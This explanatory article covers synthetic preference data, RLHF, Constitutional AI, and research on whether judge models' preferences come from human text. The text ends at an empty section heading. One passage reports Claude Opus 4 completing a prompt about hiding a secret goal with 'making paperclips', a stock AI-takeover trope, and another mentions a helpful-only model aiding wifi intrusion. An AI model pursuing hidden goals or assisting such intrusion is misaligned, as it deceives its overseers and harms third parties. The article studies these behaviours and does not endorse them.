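# Synthetic Preference Data and Human Feedback: What Language Models Take from Human Writing, and Where It Falls Short

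## How is synthetic preference data made?

Synthetic preference data is training data for language models in which a model, instead of a person, has picked the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers use it late in training to help turn a program that has learned to continue text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. At first only people could supply these judgments reliably. In December 2022 the AI company Anthropic published a method that used a model to make some of them, and model judgments have since become routine. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, calls the method the earliest documented large-scale use of this kind of synthetic data.

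One argument for trusting synthetic preference data is that the judging model learned from human writing, so its labels extend human judgment. How far that holds depends partly on who wrote the prompts and responses, and on what the model was trained on before it began judging.

### From continuing text to answering questions

A language model's training begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. People wrote most of this text, which is called the pre-training corpus. Lambert puts its usual size at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, which labs filter from a collection 10 to 20 times larger.

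The product is a base model, which only completes text. When a user typed "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B added George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A base model may even respond to a question with more questions because the corpus may contain lists of questions, as Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*.

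Post-training is everything that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. The model trains on these as it did on the corpus, by predicting the next token. But good demonstrations take skill and time to write, and for many requests nobody can say what the right response would be. According to Lambert, a core intuition of the field is that both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one.

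A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is better. A human label comes from a person, and a model label comes from a language model, called a judge model in that role. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a 2026 course, gives an example of what labelers face, in which two models each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem rhymes throughout and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other is looser and plays on the idea that goldfish remember only three seconds. There is no answer key for choosing between them. Even when a prompt has a correct answer, the label records only which response is better, and both may be wrong.

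### From pairs to scores

The classic way to train on such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced the standard early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its developers collected human labels on pairs of model outputs and used them to train a reward model, which gives any single response a score. They then adjusted the assistant so that its responses scored higher. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only for responses resembling those it trained on. The same procedure with labels from a model is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

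A reward model is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and response together. Nobody ever tells it what that number should be. It sees only which response won, so it needs a rule connecting scores to wins, and nearly everyone uses one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose each response has some positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)), and the rule becomes:

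P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73% because, as Lambert notes, only the difference matters. Training minimizes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the labeler's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picks A and 1.31 if the labeler picks B. Training on a label for B narrows the gap between the two scores and eventually moves B's score above A's.

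Random labeling errors largely cancel out over many pairs, but systematic errors accumulate because they recur in the same direction. If labelers always favor the longer response, the reward model can't distinguish that habit from a real preference, so it learns to give longer responses higher scores.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on the pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. DPO raises the probability that the model gives to each preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with a fixed reference copy of the model.

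The training algorithm handles a label the same way whether it came from a person or a model, so researchers use two other measures to check whether model labels can replace human ones. The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two labelers choose the same response. The win rate is how often a model judge or a person prefers the trained model's response to a reference response.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

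Anthropic's 2022 method is old for the field but still the clearest worked example. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant to be harmless without any human labels about harm. They instead wrote a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary English. Each of the method's two stages had sixteen principles, which the researchers say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

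The first stage produced demonstrations. It started with an assistant that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would comply with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommends a made-up app. The researchers then told the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its response. The model answered that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite its response, it advised the user against doing so. The researchers repeated this cycle four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful responses so that it would stay useful.

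Bai and colleagues found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revised responses were still generally less harmful than the originals. For their larger models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked nearly as well.

To create preference pairs, the fine-tuned model next wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate judge model then received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". Drawing a new principle for each pair made the resulting reward model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout.

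This gave 182,831 labeled comparisons about harm. The researchers added 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness that people had labeled, and trained one reward model on both sets. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF. So the founding case of AI feedback was a hybrid, because people labeled more than two fifths of its comparisons and human labels had also shaped the helpful assistant it started from.

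### How a verdict becomes a label

The judge's prompt ended with the words "The answer is:". The judge, a language model, assigned a probability to every possible continuation, and the researchers read off the probabilities of (A) and (B). If the judge gave (A) 0.45 and (B) 0.15, with the rest spread over irrelevant continuations, rescaling the two to sum to one would produce a label of 0.75 for (A) and 0.25 for (B). This is a soft label, which records the strength of the judge's preference, whereas a hard label would record only that (A) won.

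Soft labels worked much better than hard ones in this setup. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. On a set of test comparisons, they were fairly close to how often the judge was right.

They also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing. This improved the larger models' accuracy on the test comparisons, but it pushed the soft labels to extremes, because once the written reasoning favors one option, the probability of that option is close to 1. As a crude fix, they clamped every such probability to between 40 and 60 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fits a soft label t best when its two scores differ by log(t / (1 − t)), so clamping a label of 0.99 to 0.6 reduces the target gap from 4.6 to 0.4. Without the clamp, the trained assistant drifted toward more extreme responses.

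Developers now commonly ask the judge to reason before giving a verdict. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt of this kind from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. It tells the judge to compare the two responses, write a short explanation, and then give a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format that a program can read. It also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses, which suggests its designers expected both to sway the verdict. Many developers set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the judge takes the most likely continuation at each step and its verdicts vary less between runs.

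Today's judges also differ from those of 2022 in their training. In the main version of Constitutional AI, the judge was a base model that had not been trained on preference labels. Its verdicts drew on the pre-training corpus, the principle it was given, and a few worked examples in the prompt. The judge that reasoned step by step was the helpful assistant, which had already been through RLHF. Today's judges are even further from a base model. According to Lambert, the leading models are trained extensively for judging because labs need it internally and customers use it heavily, and few developers therefore build their own judge. The human writing in the pre-training corpus is only one source of any preferences such a model has.

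### What the word "synthetic" covers

In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data generated at least partly by another AI model, a definition he calls very broad. In preference data, the prompts, the responses and the labels can each come from a person or a model, so it helps to consider them separately.

The responses in preference data almost always come from models, even when the data is called human. InstructGPT's labelers compared model outputs, so people supplied only the labels and the prompts, which users had submitted to OpenAI's service. For the harm comparisons in Constitutional AI, a model gave all the labels and wrote 140,335 of the 182,831 prompts after seeing a few examples. People wrote the other 42,496 while trying to provoke bad behavior.

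Lambert calls *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) the first prominent synthetic preference dataset. It took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, some containing questions written by people and others containing prompts generated by models. For each prompt, four models chosen at random from a pool of 17 each generated a response. The pool ranged from small open models to GPT-4 and included strong and weak versions within the same model family, so that a recognizable writing style would not become a stand-in for quality.

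GPT-4 then rated all four responses together, to keep its standard consistent. It scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale. GPT-4 was also one of the models that generated the responses, so it sometimes rated its own. To turn the ratings into pairs, Cui and colleagues averaged each response's four scores and obtained 340,025 comparisons. A common alternative is to pair the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one.

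In some domains, preference pairs can be labeled without a person or a model judging the responses. For example, a developer can run a model on the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." and again without the second sentence, then pair both responses with the full prompt and mark the lowercase one as preferred. A few lines of code can check the result. Similarly, for mathematics problems with known answers, a developer can mark a correct solution as preferred over an incorrect one. Lambert counts these pairs as synthetic preference data too.

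Prompt-specific rubrics, which spread in late 2024 and 2025, are less rigid than checkable constraints but more structured than open-ended verdicts. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Five of the rubric's ten items are hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period. The other five are looser principles about clarity and style. A model usually writes the rubric, sometimes using a reference answer, and may give each item a weight. A judge model then scores responses, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce responses that score higher, often without using preference pairs. A model can therefore set the standard as well as judge by it, whereas people wrote the few principles in a constitution, which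 apply to every prompt.

| Data | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons | people | models | people |
| Constitutional AI, helpfulness | people | model | people |
| Constitutional AI, harm | 23% people, 77% model | model | base model applying a written principle |
| UltraFeedback | people and models | 17 models | GPT-4 |
| Checkable constraints | people or models | models | a program |
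| Rubrics | people or models | the model in training | judge model applying a list, usually model-written |

### Prices and practice in 2026

The price gap is enormous. Lambert estimates that as of 2026 one human preference label costs about $1, and sometimes more than $10, while a model label costs less than a cent. At those rates, 100,000 labels cost somewhere between $100,000 and over a million dollars from people, and under $1,000 from a model. (The model figure takes GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as its example. A judge that reasons at length before each verdict uses more computation, but it would have to cost a hundred times as much to close the gap.)

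Buying preference data from people is also slow. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, that delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early batches discarded. The delay matters because preference pairs appear to work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, and the model may have changed by the time the last batch arrives. A judge model can label new responses the same day.

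Synthetic data has largely replaced human data for demonstrations, but less so for preferences. Strong models now write better responses at scale than most people can, with the hardest reasoning problems the main exception. Lambert dates this change to GPT-4-class models, since earlier ones such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were too unreliable to write or grade the data. For preferences, academic studies find that cheaper model labels perform comparably to human ones, but frontier labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage and keep paying for it.

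The labs' spending is decent evidence that human data helps them, but it doesn't show how. Lambert suggests that some of the value may lie in the prompts people supply, or in the feedback users give unintentionally, more than in the labels themselves. Outsiders can't check this because, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The mix of human and model labels behind the latest models is not public either.

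Practitioners go by the rule of thumb that human labels have a lot of random error (noise) but little systematic error (bias), and that the reverse is true of model labels. In line with this, Lambert advises newcomers to start with model labels and expect to add human ones as the operation grows.

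## Why think that a model's preferences come from what people wrote?

If a base model favors one response over another, the preference has to come from the mostly human text it learned from, from the training procedure, or from the prompt. Defenders of model labels put most of the weight on the text. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The pre-training corpus is full of people judging, advising and arguing. It contains product reviews, advice columns, court opinions and long forum threads about whether somebody behaved badly.
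2. A model can't predict such text well without modeling the judgments in it. To guess how strangers will answer "Was I wrong to skip my sister's wedding?", it needs some estimate of what people think about skipping weddings.
3. A prompt can call up those judgments and apply them to a case that isn't in the corpus, such as a choice between two new responses.
4. So when a judge model labels a preference pair, its label extends human judgment.

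The idea that a model's preferences come from what people wrote is common, in various versions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues this about values in general. A model that continues human text coherently has to rely on the conventions, expectations and values its writers shared, so its answers express both knowledge and values. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) proposes a "latent value hypothesis" that pre-training stores human values in the model's internal representations and a constitution draws them out.

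The usual argument that predicting text involves modeling what it describes starts with arithmetic. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some way to multiply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this argument to people. It quotes a short story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, but David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm one. Writing that ending requires some model of what each character wants and knows.

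But a model can predict a judgment without sharing it. To predict forum posts well, it has to predict the spiteful replies as well as the kind ones. The prompt therefore has to specify whose judgment the label should follow.

### What it takes to extend a judgment

Suppose a user's friend lets the user's AI agent book a flight through her airline account, and the agent spends 40,000 of her miles by mistake. The user asks whether they owe her anything. A judge model prefers Response A, which tells the user to apologize and offer to pay for the miles, over Response B, which says the software made the mistake, so the friend should take it up with the airline.

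Extending a judgment could simply mean repeating it. If the friend had lent out a car that came back with a dent, the corpus would contain many nearly identical questions with answers, and the judge could compare the responses with those answers. But few people have written about agents that spend other people's miles, so repetition won't help much here.

The judge could also combine things that people wrote separately, such as pages on what miles cost, when airlines refund them, and how to apologize to a friend. Together these might show that A's offer is practical and that B's complaint will probably fail, but they don't settle what the user owes.

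The judge has to apply a norm to a new case. People have written at length that borrowers should pay for damage and that owners are responsible when their dog digs up a neighbor's garden. Those norms favor A if the agent is like the dog. If it is more like a faulty cash machine, B looks better, because people don't expect customers to pay for a bank's error. The corpus may contain both norms but nothing about which comparison fits. In that case, the label for A depends on the model's own choice of comparison. Most people may well make the same choice, but we would have to ask some of them to find out.

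The wording of the judge's prompt can also change the result. A principle about what a considerate friend would say points the judge toward advice columns and label A, while one about protecting the user's money points it toward consumer-rights forums and possibly label B. People wrote both kinds of text, so either label would extrapolate from judgments that people made.

For some requests, the corpus also contains no competent judgment for a model to extend. In a LessWrong discussion of the post *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do*, one participant noted that any fusion power plant blueprints now on the internet must be fictional or wrong. Another replied that the same is true of whatever people hope to get from a very advanced AI, so a good text predictor would predict a fabrication. The example of the miles is easier because people do know how to settle debts between friends.

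### Influence, reflection and substitution

"Extends human judgment" can be a modest or a very ambitious claim, and it is easy to defend the modest version and then rely on the ambitious one.

The most modest claim is that human writing influences model labels, so a different corpus would change some of them. This is hard to deny. The influence even seems to survive later training, since Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models' values differ depending on their base model. But a model can be influenced by human writing and still produce labels that hardly anyone would agree with. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response may have learned from human text that long answers tend to be careful.

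A stronger claim is that the labels mostly reflect human writing, which would mean that this writing influences them more than the judge's post-training, prompt and quirks do. One reason to doubt this is that judge models disagree with each other. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) describes four judges, three of which favored longer responses and one of which did not. Developers draw their training text from much the same web, so a difference like that probably comes from somewhere else, and the paper suggests differences in training.

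The claim that would justify dropping human labelers is that model labels can stand in for asking people. For this the labels have to match what the relevant people would say about these particular responses, including the ones unlike anything in the corpus. A judge could reflect human writing faithfully and still fail, because the people who write may not be the people who matter, and because what people publish may differ from what they would choose. So substitution needs its own test, and judges don't always pass. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), fourteen models picked the preferred piece of creative or otherwise subjective writing 53.9% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. (A judge could also match people for some other reason, such as training on human labels. But then the corpus isn't what vouches for it.)

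What counts as standing in also depends on why anyone asked people in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three reasons that developers tend to run together:

- Developers may want proxies who judge as the developers themselves would. InstructGPT's team did, and chose labelers partly for agreement with the researchers' own rankings. A model can fill this role if it passes the same check, and the origin of its preferences hardly matters.
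- They may want evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. If the community is split 60 to 40, the split is the thing to measure, and a judge that reports only the majority's choice loses it.
- They may think that people should have a say in how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne calls this authority. It comes from who decides, so no amount of accuracy gives it to a model.

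Coyne reads Constitutional AI as a mixture of the designers' preferences, which enter through the principles, and evidence from the judge's pre-training data about what a word like "harmful" means and how people apply it. This use of the argument from the corpus is fairly defensible, since billions of pages ought to be good evidence of how people use a word. They are weaker evidence of what people would want from an assistant that most of the writers had never imagined.

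### Proposals that build on human text

In the most ambitious proposal, *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023) doesn't rely on the existing corpus to supply a model's values. He starts from a problem of scale, which is that a democratic process could write a constitution but couldn't judge every data point used to train a model on it. Even a roughly representative "mini-public", a small group of citizens chosen at random to deliberate on an issue, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to run, and AI systems face millions of questions that depend on values.

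Leike's plan was to record new deliberation and have a model extend it:

1. Collect questions on which reasonable people disagree because of their values, such as how a chatbot should respond to a question about abortion.
2. Hire people from varied backgrounds to work through them together, with AI assistants looking up the facts, and record the discussions and decisions.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shaped their views.
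4. For a new question, run several copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them debate, and combine their conclusions by compromise or a vote.

Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT response that would let a user contest it and start a simulated debate. If the debate went against the response, people could review the case. He meant the system as a cheap approximation, with people still making the important decisions, and he wanted it compared regularly with real mini-publics. He acknowledged that pre-trained models carry stereotypes and were poor at simulating someone who changes their mind, and that nobody can be held responsible when a decision goes wrong.

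The proposal's subtitle refers to AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines it roughly as what existing people would want an AI to do if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood themselves perfectly. Leike's version is much more cautious. It aims at the values people hold now, and someone has to record new deliberations when those values change. Comparing the simulation with real mini-publics is the most expensive part of the proposal, but it would show where the simulation fails, and that makes the proposal a serious candidate for standing in for people.

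Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, focus more on explaining today's assistants. Under their persona selection model, pre-training teaches a language model to simulate a wide range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A preference label would then be the choice that such a character would make. One piece of their evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology", as a human author would.

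Claude Opus 4 provides a less reassuring example. When the researchers began its response with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Its training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but they are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, which people wrote as warnings. So a preference can come from human writing even if people don't approve of it, and the argument from the corpus requires that they do.

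Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, made preference pairs from web text. They started with a person's post, such as a review or a forum answer, and had a model write a question that the post would answer. The same model checked that the post contained the answer. The assistant in training then wrote several responses to the question, and a small judge model scored each one using the original post as a reference. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a pair.

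With 60,000 texts, this method brought a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a length-corrected win rate of 35.9% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat assistants. The win rate was 26.6% with prompts from UltraFeedback and the same judge scoring without a reference. Because the prompts differed too, the gap doesn't isolate what the posts contributed. In a cleaner comparison using Goodreads book reviews, the model again did better when the judge could see the review.

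The posts clearly helped, but it is less clear that the writers' preferences were the reason. Tan and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the number of posts and little on their quality. If the gains came from the writers' insight, better posts should have helped more. A reference text may mainly help a weak judge check facts. The writers also never compared two responses. Models wrote the questions and responses and scored the responses, and GPT-4 Turbo judged which trained assistant was better. The method brought little or no gain in mathematics, programming and summarization, which Tan and colleagues attributed partly to a shortage of suitable posts.

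Some advocates of synthetic data, by contrast, want to rely on human text as little as possible. They think that most web text is junk and that nobody really knows what is in it. A developer could have models write the whole corpus as a planned curriculum that shows the wanted values throughout and leaves out the unwanted behavior. Human text might be used only briefly at the end, or not at all.

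Training on a designed corpus would undermine the first step of the argument, because the corpus would contain the judgments its designers chose to include rather than a record of people judging and arguing. Some human influence would remain at first, since the models writing the corpus would themselves have learned from people. Advocates largely want to reduce that influence, because human text contains a lot that nobody wants in an assistant and a designed corpus gives the developer control. But a judge trained this way would be weak evidence of what anyone outside the project thinks.

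### Does predicting text teach judgment?

If a model's preferences come from what people wrote, a model with no post-training should be able to reproduce human moral judgments without being given human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested this on four base models. The main test used a sample of 2,024 everyday claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank that people had already judged, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice".

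When asked directly, the base models did fairly badly, and Llama 3.1 8B was only slightly better than chance. So the researchers used a search procedure that starts with random labels on a few claims and measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It then keeps changing labels to make the set more predictable and less contradictory. The procedure uses no human labels, but its final labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for every model.

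This is good evidence that pre-training teaches a model a lot about what people approve of, because the agreement could hardly have come from anywhere else. But a plain question elicited much less than the model had learned, which is a concern because judge models normally get plain questions.

The test cases were also easier than many preference pairs. In a second benchmark, ETHICS, the makers of the dataset had thrown out scenarios on which their annotators disagreed. The search did very well there on commonsense morality, where Mistral 7B went from 67% to 96%. It did worst on a task that asks which of two experiences is more pleasant, where the same model reached only 60%. That task, a comparison between two texts with no rule to apply, is the closest of them to a preference pair. Llama 3.1 70B managed 82%, so size helps. (Both benchmarks were public before developers trained these models,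 and some of the agreement could be memory.)

### How much of the corpus is still human?

In 2022, it was almost literally true that people wrote the corpus. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They estimate that the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. Since early 2025, it has grown by about 8 percentage points a year.

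Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, put the figure at only 10% for English pages in July 2026. The estimate is probably lower because Pew counted only pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined detectors and corrected for both missed pages and false alarms. Language can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Both studies suggest that the share of AI text is rising. Pew found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT came out.

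Neither number measures the machine-written share of any training corpus. Developers can still use older snapshots of the web, and they filter heavily. Filtering toward prominent sites would lower the share, since Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for the most central sites and 27.5% for the least central. But some developers add synthetic text on purpose, and the composition of the newest corpora isn't public.

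Defenders can reply that machine-written text still partly reflects human judgment, because the models that wrote it learned from people. But models also exaggerate some of the habits they learned. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes have become about twice as frequent on recent web pages since 2023, and that "it's not just X, it's Y" has nearly tripled. Models use both more than people do. These counts measure style and don't show that judgments drift in the same way. Models can influence each other's judgments more directly, though. Marks and colleagues point out that text about earlier chatbots seems to influence the characters current assistants play, so a new model's idea of a good response may come partly from older models.

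### What post-training changes

Today's judges have been through long post-training, unlike the base model that judged for Constitutional AI, and there is now good evidence that this makes them less like people in at least one respect. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models predict each person's next response in transcripts of behavioral experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted responses better than the post-trained model built on it.

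The differences are small. Training to follow instructions reduced performance by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and training to reason reduced it by 0.14. But in Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap between base and post-trained models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. Post-trained models give less varied answers, which would lower their performance on this measure, but Binz and colleagues found that this alone doesn't explain the result.

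Alizadeh and colleagues found that, when simply asked, post-trained Llama models agreed with human moral judgments about 8 percentage points more often than the base versions did, so base models aren't necessarily better judges. This is compatible with the result from Binz and colleagues, because they measured whether a model predicts what people do, including their mistakes in reasoning tasks. Post-training removes many of those mistakes from a model's answers, but a judge model is supposed to predict what people would approve of. The effect of post-training also varies. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human behavior in experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

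Defenders mainly reply that post-training selects from what the model already learned and adds little. Marks and colleagues collect evidence for this. When researchers break a model's internal activity into separate features, most of these features represent similar things before and after post-training, and one study found that fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained model. Another study found that the internal direction separating Assistant-like characters from other characters already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

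One of their own experiments makes the reply harder to use, because it tests preferences directly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability problem, which the model favors, and poisoning a city's water, which it strongly disfavors. The text stopped just before the result. The model continued it with the side that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across fifty such variants, it consistently leaned toward the tasks it favored, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

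A defender can still argue that the base model simulates characters of every kind, whose preferences cancel out until post-training settles on one. That may be right, in which case people's writing supplied the possible characters and the developer's training determined which of them gives the labels. Human writing would still influence the labels, but whether they "mostly reflect" it depends on how much the choice of character affects them. For a judge that picks between two responses, that choice probably matters a lot.

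The reply may also weaken with time. In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, one reader raised the *AI 2027* scenario, in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pre-training and starts to change what models are like. Marks and colleagues likewise expect much larger post-training to make models less like their base models. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but they have the impression, which they admit is only intuitive, that this hadn't yet made the persona model a worse guide.

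## Can the influence of pre-training text on preference judgments be measured?

Researchers can partly measure this influence. They can give the same preference data to models with different pre-training and check whether the results still differ. They can also change the corpus and train again, which costs far more but gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. A third method is to follow one model through post-training and record when its values shift. The effects of pre-training persist in some experiments and are very easy to override in others, so the findings seem at first to contradict each other.

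### Freedom and love

Many open reward models start from Llama or from Google's Gemma models. Christian and colleagues studied how much the starting model still influences a reward model's scores. They examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, using exhaustive token search. In this method, the reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question that calls for one word, and the researcher sorts the tokens by score. The result doesn't depend on which answers a model produces.

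A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Llama-based reward model scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both models on the same preference data.

To check that the result didn't depend on one question, they wrote 54 versions, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. Scoring a whole vocabulary 54 times takes a lot of computation, so they used only words from dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. One dictionary supplied 263 words about agency (success, freedom, ability) or communion (love, family, friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the group averages were about 0.4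 standard deviations apart. The difference was consistent, but the groups overlapped a lot. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a rank drawn at random from the group that favors a kind of word would be higher than one drawn from the other group about 61% of the time.

When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a reward model might give certain words high scores whatever the question. Something like this seems to happen with a second dictionary, of 2,040 words about moral concerns. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did as both the best thing and the worst thing, so it is hard to interpret this as a difference in values.

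The difference is also only relative, because even the Llama-based models had more tokens about communion than about agency among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

### Back to the base model

Christian and colleagues next ranked words by their probability as answers in the underlying language models, instead of by reward. They compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on 82 nouns that both vocabularies contain. They found the same split in the instruction-tuned versions, from which developers often build reward models, and also in the base versions, before any post-training.

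They also found a way to search the whole vocabulary for differences between two language models. In RLHF with the usual penalty, the trained model's probability for a response is its starting probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled. Run backwards, this means that the difference between any two models' log-probabilities acts as a reward that would turn one model into the other. The trouble is that huge differences can arise between tokens that neither model would ever produce. So they weighted each difference by the average of the two probabilities:

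score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Suppose Gemma gives "Love" a probability p of 0.6 and Llama gives it a probability q of 0.1. The score is 0.35 × (−1.79), or about −0.63. A junk token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a hundred million in Llama has a much larger log difference, 9.2, but its score is practically zero.

With real probabilities and more than 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, so it was the word that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B. "Love" came second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned models from the two families, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap mostly grew with model size, so larger models don't seem to converge on one answer.

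### The same preference data from two starting points

The ten reward models differed in more than their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and kept everything else identical, including the preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss.

With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early as the two models' scores moved toward each other, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. By the end, the Gemma-based model's scores had risen for words like "choice" and fallen for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores had risen for "marriages" and "families" and fallen for "accuracy".

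In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, using more pairs helped, and it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the gap. The source of the pairs made little difference.

Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned toward communion more strongly than the Gemma ones, and they still differed from both other families after training on about 100,000 preference pairs. Another group trained Llama- and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, and those still differed strikingly. But that group's method deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings, so the result doesn't show what that many pairs would do in ordinary training.

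This is strong evidence that the choice of starting model causes lasting differences in values, at least on these dimensions. If a reward model retains these differences after tens of thousands of corrections, a base model that labels pairs with no preference training, like the main judge in Constitutional AI, presumably retains more of them.

The experiments can't identify the texts responsible. Llama and Gemma come from companies with different corpora, filters and training recipes, and any of these could produce the split. Nor do the results show that either answer is representative, since nobody compared the models' rankings with those of a human population. (Whose writing is in the corpus to begin with is a separate problem.)

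### Can anyone trace a preference to particular texts?

Researchers can measure this influence to some extent when a developer publishes the whole corpus, as the nonprofit Ai2 does for its Olmo models. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes work by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, who sampled 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion documents and estimated how much each sampled document affected Olmo 3's answers on four benchmarks. Answers about social situations depended unusually heavily on literature, question-and-answer threads, customer support and writing about social life. When the researchers made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its social reasoning score fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

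That fits the idea that models learn about people from people's stories and conversations, but the benchmark measures an ability, not a preference.

Tracing a model's leanings to specific training text may be harder, even in the much smaller datasets used for post-training. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee removed the demonstrations that seemed to teach Olmo various habits and retrained it. Most habits barely changed, including a liberal lean and a tendency to write "your feelings are valid". Their methods may have picked the wrong demonstrations, or such traits may be spread so thinly through the data that no small set is responsible.

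### Changing the corpus on purpose

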